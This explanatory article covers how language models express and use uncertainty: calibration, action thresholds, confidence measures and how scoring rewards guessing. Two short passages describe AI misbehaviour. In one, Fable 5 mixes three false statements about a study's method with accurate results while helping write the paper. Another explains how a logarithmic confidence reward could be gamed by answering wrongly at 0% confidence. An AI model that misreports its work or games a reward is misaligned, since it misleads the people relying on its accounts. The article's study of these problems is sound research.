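# How Language Models Make Decisions Under Uncertainty, Compared with Tasks That Have One Right Answer

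## What uncertainty is and what a good decision under it requires

A language model is a computer program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats the process. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on such models. Some of the questions people ask them have one right answer. Others are about things that are only more or less likely, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan or whether a headache needs a brain scan, so the model has to work with probabilities.

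Multiplying 17 by 24 is a deterministic task, meaning a task with one correct answer. An ideal model puts all its probability on 408 and writes it every time. Rolling a fair die is a probabilistic task, because even someone who reasons perfectly from everything known beforehand cannot tell which face will come up. The ideal response depends on the request. If a user asks for the probability of a six, the model should always answer one sixth. If a user asks the model to simulate a roll, it should give the six faces equal probability, so that each comes up in about a sixth of the runs. A model that writes "4" every time fails at this, although no single "4" is a mistake.

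### Chance and ignorance

Uncertainty can come from chance in the outcome itself, as with the toss of a fair coin, or from ignorance, which more information would reduce. Researchers usually call the first kind "aleatoric" and the second "epistemic". *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) traces the words to the Latin *alea*, the rolling of dice, and the Greek *episteme*, knowledge.

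*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) compares guessing whether a coin will land heads or tails with guessing whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". A person who knows no Swahili may find the two options equally likely in both cases, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word. Uncertainty about a single coin toss can also change from chance to ignorance. In Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist*, the statistician David Spiegelhalter imagines asking someone for the probability of heads, then flipping the coin, peeking at it, covering it up and asking again. Most people would grudgingly repeat "50–50", although the outcome is no longer random and they just don't know it.

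Many real questions involve both ignorance and chance. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) uses the example of tossing a coin with an unknown bias. Each toss gives some information about the bias, so ignorance shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tosses. Going from 10 tosses to 1,000 cuts it tenfold, while the next 1,000 cut it by a factor of only 1.41. More tosses don't make the next one less random, so if the coin is fair, the probability of heads is still 50% after a million tosses.

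A single probability cannot show how much uncertainty comes from chance and how much from lack of knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that heads has a probability of one half both for a coin known to be fair and for a coin one knows nothing about. The difference may not matter to someone who must bet on one toss right now. It matters a great deal to someone who may toss the coin a few times first, because practice tosses are useful only with the unknown coin.

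Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance also depends on how one models the situation. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) treats a fair die roll as pure chance as long as nobody gathers further variables. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues note that someone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict its landing better than by guessing, so what looked like chance becomes ignorance.

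Experts disagree on how to define epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. In their position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) consider a learner who knows that an event is either certain or impossible, as when a coin has either two heads or two tails. One school calls this maximal epistemic uncertainty because the two remaining hypotheses disagree completely. Another calls it close to minimal because only two hypotheses remain. A third uses "epistemic" for the uncertainty a practitioner intends to reduce and "aleatoric" for the rest. This third definition is enough for judging most decisions, provided one states what information the decision-maker has and could still get.

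### From token probabilities to text

Language models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) breaks text generation into steps. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called softmax turns the scores into token probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. The part of the system called the decoder then selects one token. The system adds it to the text and repeats the process, so an early choice can affect everything after it.

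In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) give the example of a model predicting the next word after "So long and thanks for". The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. A decoder that samples from these probabilities will write "all" in about 44% of runs.

Temperature changes the odds. Before applying softmax, the system divides each raw score by a number T, the temperature. This amounts to raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is again 1. If the four words were the only candidates, the result would be:

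| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| the | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| your | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| that | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

As the temperature approaches 0, the model always picks the most likely token, which engineers call greedy decoding. At 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them, and at very high temperatures all tokens become about equally likely (*The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, 2026). Greedy decoding works for 17 × 24 but not for simulating a die, because even a model that gave each face a probability of exactly one sixth would write the same face in every run. Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues note in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) that production models run at a hidden temperature that users cannot set.

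A model acquires its token probabilities in stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token in vast amounts of text. Jurafsky and Martin name two later stages, both part of post-training: instruction tuning, which continues the training on instructions paired with suitable responses, and alignment, which steers the model towards responses that people prefer. For models with a reasoning mode, which write out intermediate thinking before they answer, developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* that this reward depends on a correct final answer, not on valid intermediate steps.

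In pretraining, a model does best by matching its token probabilities to how often each continuation occurs in text. Post-training optimizes for good answers instead, so the probabilities may no longer reflect those frequencies.

### Where a model's probability shows itself

Suppose a user asks a language model whether it will rain tomorrow. A researcher can look for the model's probability of rain by comparing the token probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The researcher can also ask the model for a probability and get an answer such as "70%" or "quite likely". A third method is to observe what the model does, such as whether it advises moving a picnic indoors.

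All three readings have problems. Token probabilities apply to wordings, and one answer can have many wordings. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali" are equally correct. A model may therefore split its probability between them even when it is not uncertain about the fact. Longer answers are even harder to interpret. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Kang, Bakman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the model produces a new distribution at every token and never a single distribution over complete answers.

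A stated probability is text, so it has a token probability of its own. A model that writes "30%" in every run puts nearly all its token probability on those characters, even though "30%" conveys uncertainty about the world. Behaviour depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the outcomes are, so one cannot infer a probability from it without knowing the stakes.

The readings can also disagree. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, describe a model that gives an event a 60% probability and then rejects a bet on it at 2:1 odds. If the bet wins 2 units or loses 1, it gains 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 units on average, so the refusal seems inconsistent with the stated probability. They propose treating every output as a noisy measurement of one hidden quantity, the model's degree of belief, and checking how well that quantity predicts the model's other outputs.

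*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) uses a different check. An observer who already knows the model's stated probability should learn nothing more about the outcome from seeing the model's action. If the action does help predict the outcome, the model based it on something that the stated probability left out.

### Calibration and discrimination

Probability forecasts can be tested over a long series, but no single event can show whether a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was right. It either rains or it doesn't, and no instrument measures the true probability, as Spiegelhalter remarks in Scientific American. Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. For example, it rains on 70% of the days for which a calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain.

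The same test works for confidence in deterministic answers. Of the sums that a model marks as 90% certain, nine in ten should be correct. A common measure is the expected calibration error, which Yang and colleagues describe. It sorts answers into bins of similar confidence and averages the gap between each bin's average confidence and its success rate.

Calibration alone does not make a forecast very useful. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. This forecaster lacks discrimination, the ability to give higher probabilities to cases that turn out true than to those that turn out false. A forecaster who announces 80% before every rainy day and 60% before every dry one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Scoring rules for forecasts measure both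 qualities in a single score.

### Expected value, utility and attitude to risk

A decision-maker needs to know how much each possible outcome is worth as well as how likely it is. The expected value of a gamble is the average of its payoffs, each weighted by its probability, so a 50% chance of $100 and otherwise nothing has an expected value of $50. A risk-neutral person values this gamble at $50, a risk-averse person at less, and a risk-seeking person at more.

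Risk aversion is not necessarily an error, because utility, which measures how much money is worth to a person, may not rise in proportion to the amount. Suppose a person's utility grows with the square root of money. Then $100 is worth 10 units, and the gamble has an expected utility of 5 units, the same as a sure $25. The gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure sum that is exactly as good, is therefore $25, so this person would gladly swap the gamble for $30.

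The mathematician Frank Ramsey showed in 1926 that one can derive the laws of probability from a person's preferences among gambles, as Spiegelhalter recounts in Scientific American. Later work by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern and by Leonard Savage made expected utility the standard of rational choice. Under this standard, a rational person takes the action whose possible results have the highest average utility.

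### The action threshold

Many practical decisions are between acting and holding back, such as whether to treat a patient or wait, or whether to block a payment or let it through. Acting needlessly has cost c_FP (for "false positive"), failing to act when the event happens has cost c_FN (for "false negative"), and the right choice has zero cost.

Let p be the probability of the event. Acting is needless with probability 1 − p, so its average cost is (1 − p) × c_FP. Holding back is a mistake with probability p, so its average cost is p × c_FN. Acting is therefore cheaper when

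(1 − p) × c_FP < p × c_FN.

Adding p × c_FP to both sides gives c_FP < p × (c_FP + c_FN). Dividing by the sum of the costs shows that one should act whenever p lies above

p* = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

The action threshold is the probability above which acting has a lower expected loss than holding back. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.30, a needless action carries a loss of 20, and a missed event carries a loss of 80. The expected loss is 0.70 × 20 = 14 from acting and 0.30 × 80 = 24 from holding back, so one should act even though the event probably won't happen. The threshold here is 20 / (20 + 80) = 0.20, which is below 0.30. Acting is the right policy even though it will turn out to be needless in seven cases out of ten. Unlike a wrong answer to 17 × 24, a needless action here does not reveal a mistake in the working. If the two losses were swapped, the threshold would rise to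 0.80, and the same 30% probability would call for holding back.

The threshold for acting depends only on the ratio between the loss from acting unnecessarily and the loss from failing to act when needed. In an example from Yamin and colleagues, unnecessary academic support for a student counts as a loss of 100 and a missed dropout as a loss of 1,000, so support is worthwhile when the dropout risk is about 9% or higher. Smolin and Wilder express a single threshold in three ways: act above 33%, count a miss as twice as bad as a false alarm, or accept a bet at 2:1. The formula also covers actions that cost something even when they are needed, such as buying insurance. A premium of 20 against a loss of 100 wastes 20 if nothing happens and saves 80 if the loss occurs, so the threshold is again 0.20.

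The rule assumes that the costs express what the outcomes are worth to the decision-maker, including their attitude to risk, and it needs both costs. If the cost of a needless intervention isn't given, there is no threshold. In that case, Yamin and colleagues count a response as correct if it reports the probability, names the missing cost and makes no decision.

The probability estimate need not be exact, because an error does harm only when a threshold lies between the estimate and the true probability. If the threshold for acting is 20%, a decision-maker who estimates a 60% risk at 25% will still act. One who estimates a 30% risk at 15% will hold back, and the average loss will be 24 instead of 14.

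*Bellman Language Models* (2026) works through a case from software testing at Mozilla. A failed test may point to a real fault in new code or to a passing glitch. Dismissing it as a glitch wastes two developer-hours if the fault was real, and withdrawing the new code wastes one if the failure was only a glitch. Passing the case to a person takes a quarter of an hour either way. Dismissing the failure loses the least time on average when the probability of a real fault is below 0.125, withdrawing the code does when it is above 0.75, and asking a person does in between. A model that estimates the probability at 0.3 when it is really 0.5 still chooses correctly, because asking a person is the best option at both values.

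Systematic errors are more dangerous, even when they leave the order of the cases intact. Suppose three payments have true fraud probabilities of 5%, 15% and 30%, and a model reports 10%, 30% and 60%. The ranking is correct, but at a threshold of 20% the model blocks the middle payment, which should have gone through. Raising the threshold to 40% would correct this, whereas no threshold would give the right decisions if the model ranked the 15% payment above the 30% one. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026), a study of training on pairwise comparisons, separates calibration loss from ranking loss by judging decisions first under a fixed threshold and then under one re-tuned to the model's own numbers.

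The derivation also separates estimating p from choosing an action. The evidence alone should determine p, and the stakes should affect only the choice. A model can therefore go wrong by changing its stated probability when only the stakes have changed, or by taking an action that does not follow from the probability it stated. Yamin and colleagues measure these failures separately because checking only the final action would not distinguish them.

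## Stating confidence in an answer that is right or wrong

Thomas Jefferson was the third president of the United States, and chance plays no part in that. If a language model is unsure whether the answer is Jefferson or James Monroe, the uncertainty comes entirely from gaps in its knowledge. A user may still want to know the probability that the model's answer is right. Factual questions, sums and proofs are the simplest tests of how models handle uncertainty, because researchers can check every answer against a key.

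### Three ways to read a model's confidence

Token probabilities work best as a measure of confidence on multiple-choice questions, where every option has a letter and the probabilities of the letters form a complete distribution over the answers. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from Claude's developer Anthropic, stresses that the model has to see the options before it answers, because otherwise it splits its probability between different wordings of the same answer. For free-form questions, the researchers had the model write an answer, then showed it that answer and asked whether it was true or false. They used the token probability of "True" as the model's confidence.

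Using a model's stated confidence requires no access to its internals, but the number depends on the prompt. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when models from two families rated the same fixed answers again under equivalent prompts. The ratings moved by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, and for 4% to 9% of the answers, the rating crossed a cut-off of 0.8.

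Researchers can also measure confidence by asking the same question many times and counting how often the model gives the same answer. If seven of ten runs name Jefferson, the confidence is 70%. This takes ten times as much computation as a single answer, and someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, used another language model to do this. Sampling is unnecessary for multiple-choice questions, because the token probabilities of the letters already show how often each answer would come up.

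### Computing calibration error and AUROC

Suppose a model answers 20 questions and states one of three confidence levels each time.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Correct | Share correct | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 8 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 6 | 3 | 50% | 25 points |
| 55% | 4 | 1 | 25% | 30 points |

The expected calibration error weights each gap by the number of answers at that confidence level, which gives (10 × 15 + 6 × 25 + 4 × 30) / 20 = 21 points, or 0.21. This model is overconfident at every level, but an equally underconfident model would get the same score because the measure uses only the size of each gap.

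The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation. The 12 correct and 8 wrong answers form 96 pairs. Confidence is higher for the correct answer in 57 pairs and tied in 28, so AUROC is (57 + 14) / 96 = 0.74.

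The Brier score combines both qualities. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. The next table compares the model with two alternatives that give the same 20 answers.

| Confidence | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As stated (95%, 75%, 55%) | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
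| 60% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Corrected to 80%, 50%, 25% | 0 | 0.74 | 0.19 |

A model that states 60% confidence in every answer has no calibration error if 60% of its answers are right, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives this as the reason for also reporting AUROC, which measures that distinction. A table that converts stated confidence into corrected confidence can repair bad calibration as long as right answers tend to get higher stated confidence than wrong ones.

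*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) found the same split in real data. It examined 554 placement decisions by OpenAI's GPT-4.1, of which 53% were correct. The average token probability was 97% and the average stated confidence was 55%, so calibration error was much higher for token probabilities (0.44) than for stated confidence (0.15). The two measures were about equally mediocre at separating right decisions from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.64 for token probabilities and 0.65 for stated confidence.

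### How human feedback changed calibration

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) straight after pretraining. The largest ones were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, even on logic problems that were difficult for them and on questions built around common misconceptions. Calibration improved with model size and with a few solved examples in the prompt. It got much worse when "none of the above" replaced one of the options, because the models chose that option too rarely.

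Kadavath and colleagues also examined models after reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that rewards responses people prefer. These models appeared badly calibrated, which the researchers had expected because such training concentrates probability on whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on three tests. Changing the temperature does not change the ranking of the options, so the training had mainly made the probabilities too extreme.

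A year later, Tian and colleagues asked whether stated numbers could get around the damage. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 on trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). GPT-4's calibration errors were:

| How Tian and colleagues read GPT-4's confidence | Trivia | Science | Misconceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
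| One answer with a stated probability | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses, each with a stated probability | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |

Asking for four guesses helped most on the harder questions. Tian and colleagues took the idea from psychology research showing that people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. They found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than agreement among repeated answers. This result is often described as a comparison with token probabilities, but the study estimated those from agreement because several of the companies did not release them. There were exceptions, such as the science questions, where Claude 1's single stated number was worse calibrated than its agreement.

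Post-training does not always harm calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) measured token-based confidence on 500 user requests that models had to sort by purpose. Instruction tuning cut the calibration error of Qwen2.5-7B from 0.173 to 0.066 and that of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.396 to 0.329, though these results come from one dataset and an approximate measure.

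### Reasoning models and the frontier models of 2026

Tian and colleagues (2023) found that letting a model think in writing before it answered did not make its stated confidence better calibrated. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) did find a benefit: the Qwen3 model was much better calibrated with its reasoning mode on than off. Ordinary models also improved when the prompt contained three examples of slow, exploratory thinking, so the benefit seems to come from the thinking itself rather than from something else about reasoning models.

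In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on difficult logic puzzles from the US law school admission test but mostly underconfident on easy science and reading questions. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect and have observed it in people since the 1970s. It arises whenever confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does.

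Their study also includes a probabilistic task, which allows a direct comparison. Given a person's sex and current age, the model guesses their age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability. For the one-year margin, models stated 34% on average when the true figure was 10%. For the 20-year margin, they stated 81% when the true figure was 92%. Models were thus overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, whether the uncertainty came from ignorance or chance.

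Reasoning models did far better on this task, with an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the other models. Their stated probabilities had a correlation of 0.94 with the true ones, compared with 0.48 for the other models. Claude Haiku 3 did worst, stating 80% confidence on average when its guesses had a 53% chance of being right. Some models may have seen the life tables in training, which would help them on this task.

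The newer frontier models differ more in their stated confidence than their accuracy would suggest. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, a study from the company Toryx, Sánchez (2026) asked six companies' flagship models 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times each. When given only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated at least 90% confidence in all 123 of its answers. Its average stated confidence was 98.5%, but 83% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a wider range of confidence levels. It was right 95% of the time when it stated 90% or more, and 65% of the time when it stated 80% to 89%.

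On an easier chart-reading quiz in the same study, GPT-5.6-sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and was right 97.1% of the time. The two figures were close because the quiz was easy; the model stated almost the same confidence on the documents, where its accuracy was 14 points lower. The document results need some caution because Sánchez's automatic grader rejected some correct answers over their format, such as "$8.4M" where the key had "$8.4 million". Such errors make a model look more overconfident than it is.

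Very hard questions produce the largest calibration errors. *Humanity's Last Exam* is a set of 2,500 expert-reviewed questions, for which Scale AI, one of its organisers, computes a calibration error from the models' stated confidence. The formula squares the gaps before averaging, so large gaps count for more than in the example above. In the February 2026 results listed in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 46% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 50%, and Claude Opus 4.6 answered 34% correctly, with an error of 46%. Llama 4 Maverick, from 2025, answered 6% correctly, with an error of 83%, so it must have been very confident in nearly everything it got wrong. Mistakes in the answer key inflate these calibration errors somewhat. The research organisation FutureHouse estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the answers to text-only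 chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect.

More accurate models are not reliably better calibrated. On mathematical proof tasks, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5, although Claude was right only 41% of the time. Gemini 3 had the second-highest accuracy but an error of 0.27.

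Stated confidence still compares well with agreement among repeated answers. In Meyer and colleagues' study of 100 trivia questions, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.96 and 0.94 for the two model families. Agreement with three further samples reached only 0.77 and 0.79, and combining the two measures brought no reliable gain. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a gain from combining them. In one set of tasks with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, stated confidence reached 0.77, agreement 0.76 and the combination 0.84. Meyer and colleagues had only eight or nine wrong answers per model, so they could easily have missed a gain of that size.

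### Rewarding calibrated confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning for reasoning gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The stated confidence has no effect on the reward, so the reward does not train the model to state its confidence accurately. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues at MIT subtract a Brier penalty from this reward. If the model states confidence q, the reward is 1 − (1 − q)² for a correct answer and −q² for a wrong one.

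Suppose the answer is right with probability p. The average reward is then

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q².

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence, q, equals the probability that its answer is right, p. If p = 0.6, a model that states 100% gets an average reward of 0.20, and one that states 60% gets 0.36. When q = p, the average reward is p², which increases with p, so the model also gains from choosing the answer most likely to be right.

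*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a logarithmic penalty, another standard way to score forecasts, would invite cheating because it has no upper limit. When p = 0.6 and the model honestly states 60% confidence, the average logarithmic penalty is 0.67, so the average reward is −0.07. The model could earn 0 instead by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating 0% confidence. Under the Brier penalty, an honest attempt never earns less than 0 on average.

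Later methods have the model state its confidence at more than one point. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence stated during the reasoning as well as confidence in the final answer. *CALIBER* (2026) separates confidence stated before reasoning, which can reflect only the question, from confidence stated after it, which can also reflect how the reasoning went.

All of these rewards require an answer key. Their practical value depends on whether the skill carries over to questions outside the training data, which have no answer key.

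### What ten models learned about their own accuracy

In early work, Kadavath and colleagues trained a 52-billion-parameter model on trivia to predict, before answering, whether it knew the answer. Its predictions had an AUROC of 0.86 on new trivia questions but only 0.61 on a story-completion task. Without this training, such predictions can be weak even on trivia. In *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025) asked the small model Phi-3-mini whether it could answer each question, and used the probability of the token "Yes" as its confidence. The AUROC was 0.65 on trivia and 0.53 on school mathematics, where it was barely above guessing.

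In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) investigated what a model learns from this kind of training. Metacognition is knowledge about one's own knowledge. They used ten open-weight models, including versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi. The multiple-choice questions covered general academic subjects, medicine, and arithmetic such as 48,213 × 87. The models had to answer without written reasoning, so the questions mostly tested what they already had stored.

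For each question, they computed two quantities from the token probabilities. Accuracy was the probability of the correct option. Output consistency measured how concentrated the probabilities were, whichever option they favoured. It equals 1 − H / log M, where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. It ranges from 0, when all options are equally likely, to 1, when one option has all the probability.

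They then trained each model to predict its accuracy before it answered. The training adjusted a small set of added weights and a probe, a simple formula that turns the model's internal state into a number between 0 and 1. The penalty was the squared difference between the predicted and true accuracy. They kept whole topics, such as ophthalmology, philosophy and easy multiplication, out of the training data for later testing.

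Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy, averaging 0.04. After training, the correlation on the held-out topics was 0.73, and it rose for every model and dataset. Part of the increase may come from the change in method, since the first figure uses written numbers and the second uses the probe.

On held-out easy multiplication, which closely resembles the other arithmetic in the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with its accuracy and 0.84 with its consistency. On unfamiliar held-out medical topics, its confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Yax and colleagues had trained the model only to predict accuracy, but on unfamiliar topics it mostly predicted how concentrated its own answers would be.

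The other models generally followed the same pattern. When models had trained on arithmetic, their confidence tracked accuracy on arithmetic and consistency on everything else. Across 38,581 test questions, the more a question differed from the training questions, the more closely confidence matched consistency. During training, confidence began to track consistency before accuracy. For academic and medical subjects, it never tracked accuracy beyond the questions in the training set.

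Consistency misses some errors because its formula doesn't use the answer key. Suppose a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others. Its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct, but its accuracy is 97% if that option is correct and 1% if it is wrong. A confidence signal based on consistency is equally high in both cases, although high confidence is justified only in the first. Such a signal can catch questions on which the model spreads its probability across several options, but not wrong answers to which it assigns nearly all the probability.

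In the medical results, Qwen3.5-9B strongly overestimated its accuracy on questions where it reliably chose the same wrong option. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the success rate of blind guessing, although its true accuracy on many questions was close to zero. Repeated sampling can also miss errors that a model makes consistently. In the study by Meyer and colleagues, all samples agreed with the wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight.

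Yax and colleagues repeated the experiment with the probe halfway through the network. The original probe sat at the very end, where the model computes its answer probabilities, so it might only have picked those up. The halfway probe still tracked consistency, but the advantage for accuracy on arithmetic almost disappeared. The researchers conclude that a general estimate of its own consistency forms inside the model, whereas information about its accuracy is more like a track record memorised for familiar topics. A model has no direct access to the truth, and its training text contains falsehoods, so how firmly it holds a belief may be its best general guide to whether the belief is true.

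The experiments tested small, compressed models answering factual questions without reasoning, so they could not show whether a model that works through a problem would notice a contradiction and abandon its first answer. Comparing models from different companies might also expose errors that one model makes every time, provided the others do not share them. Sánchez found that models from six companies partly share their errors, with an average correlation between which questions they got right of 0.43, or 0.21 after a provisional correction of the grading.

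### Confidence in words

In ordinary conversation, models usually express confidence with phrases like "probably" or "I'm not certain" rather than percentages, so readers have to estimate the probability themselves. Tian and colleagues had models choose from a list of phrases ranging from "almost certain" to "almost no chance". They converted the phrases into probabilities both by using the values that 123 people had given them in a separate social media survey and by measuring how often the model was right when it used each phrase.

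For GPT-4 on trivia, the two conversions worked about equally well, with calibration errors of 0.051 and 0.056. On questions about common misconceptions, the human meanings gave an error of 0.241 and the measured ones 0.082. The human values were the same on both tests, so answers given with the same phrases must have been right at different rates on the two kinds of question. Someone who learned from trivia how much to trust GPT-4's "likely" would have misjudged it on misconceptions. However, phrases with their human meanings gave smaller errors than a single stated percentage on both science and misconceptions, so words were not clearly worse than numbers.

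An "85%" stated by a language model can also be closer to a verbal category such as "quite likely" than to a measurement. In Michael and colleagues' life-expectancy task, 91% of the probabilities stated by non-reasoning models were multiples of five, as were 61% of those stated by reasoning models. GPT-4o and three other models gave only multiples of five. In contrast, fewer than 1% of token probabilities are multiples of five.

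A model's hedging can match its accuracy or its internal uncertainty, which are two different things. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) tested the second in Llama-3.1-8B by comparing its stated confidence with the spread of its token probabilities when it answered the same question separately. The two agreed better than chance after pretraining alone, and instruction tuning and further training brought them closer. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (2025) includes a similar test, in which a model has to pick which of two questions it answers more consistently when asked repeatedly. The results of Yax and colleagues show why a model could pass both tests perfectly and still write "almost certain" beside a wrong answer about which it has little internal uncertainty.

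Longer texts are harder, because one answer can mix claims that deserve very different confidence. Meyer and colleagues checked 100 claims from biographies in which the model had stated its confidence in each claim. Its confidence was only modestly lower for claims that the evidence contradicted than for claims that the evidence supported. Sánchez describes a single case from September 2026 in which Fable 5, while helping to prepare the paper, presented accurate tables of results together with three false statements about how the study worked, with no obvious difference in tone. Sánchez noticed the problem by challenging inconsistencies in the model's account, then checked the source documents.

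## Answering or declining when a mistake is costly

Suppose a language model estimates a 60% chance that it can correctly name who wrote a song. It can name someone or write "I don't know". The question has one right answer, but the model must decide under uncertainty whether to answer it. The best choice depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

### Why guessing pays when a blank scores zero

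Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than declining to answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this argument to explain why models still hallucinate, or produce plausible but false statements. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Even a random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so this scoring still favors guessing.

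"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines how ten influential tests score "I don't know". Nine give it no credit. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade each response on a ten-point scale, and under its instructions "I don't know" may score lower than an answer with factual errors. Developers use such scores to choose training data, methods and finished models, which leads them to favour models that guess.

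Scoring explains why models still guess after post-training, but the tendency starts in pretraining. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can only know the ones it has seen. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors for models whose token probabilities match their training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, such a model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes.

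### How a penalty changes the best policy

Now suppose a wrong answer loses L points. Answering then earns p − (1 − p) × L points on average, which is above zero when p is greater than L / (1 + L). This is the action threshold again, with L as the loss from answering wrongly and 1 as the loss from withholding a right answer.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answer if p is above | Average score at p = 0.60 | At p = 0.80 | At p = 0.95 |
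|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty and the threshold in the question, so that a model can guess in an exam and decline to answer elsewhere. The journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), shows how a penalty changes the scores of two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The last column below scores the same answers with a penalty of 1.

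| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Score without penalty | Score with penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | 0.21 | −0.56 |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | 0.16 | −0.05 |

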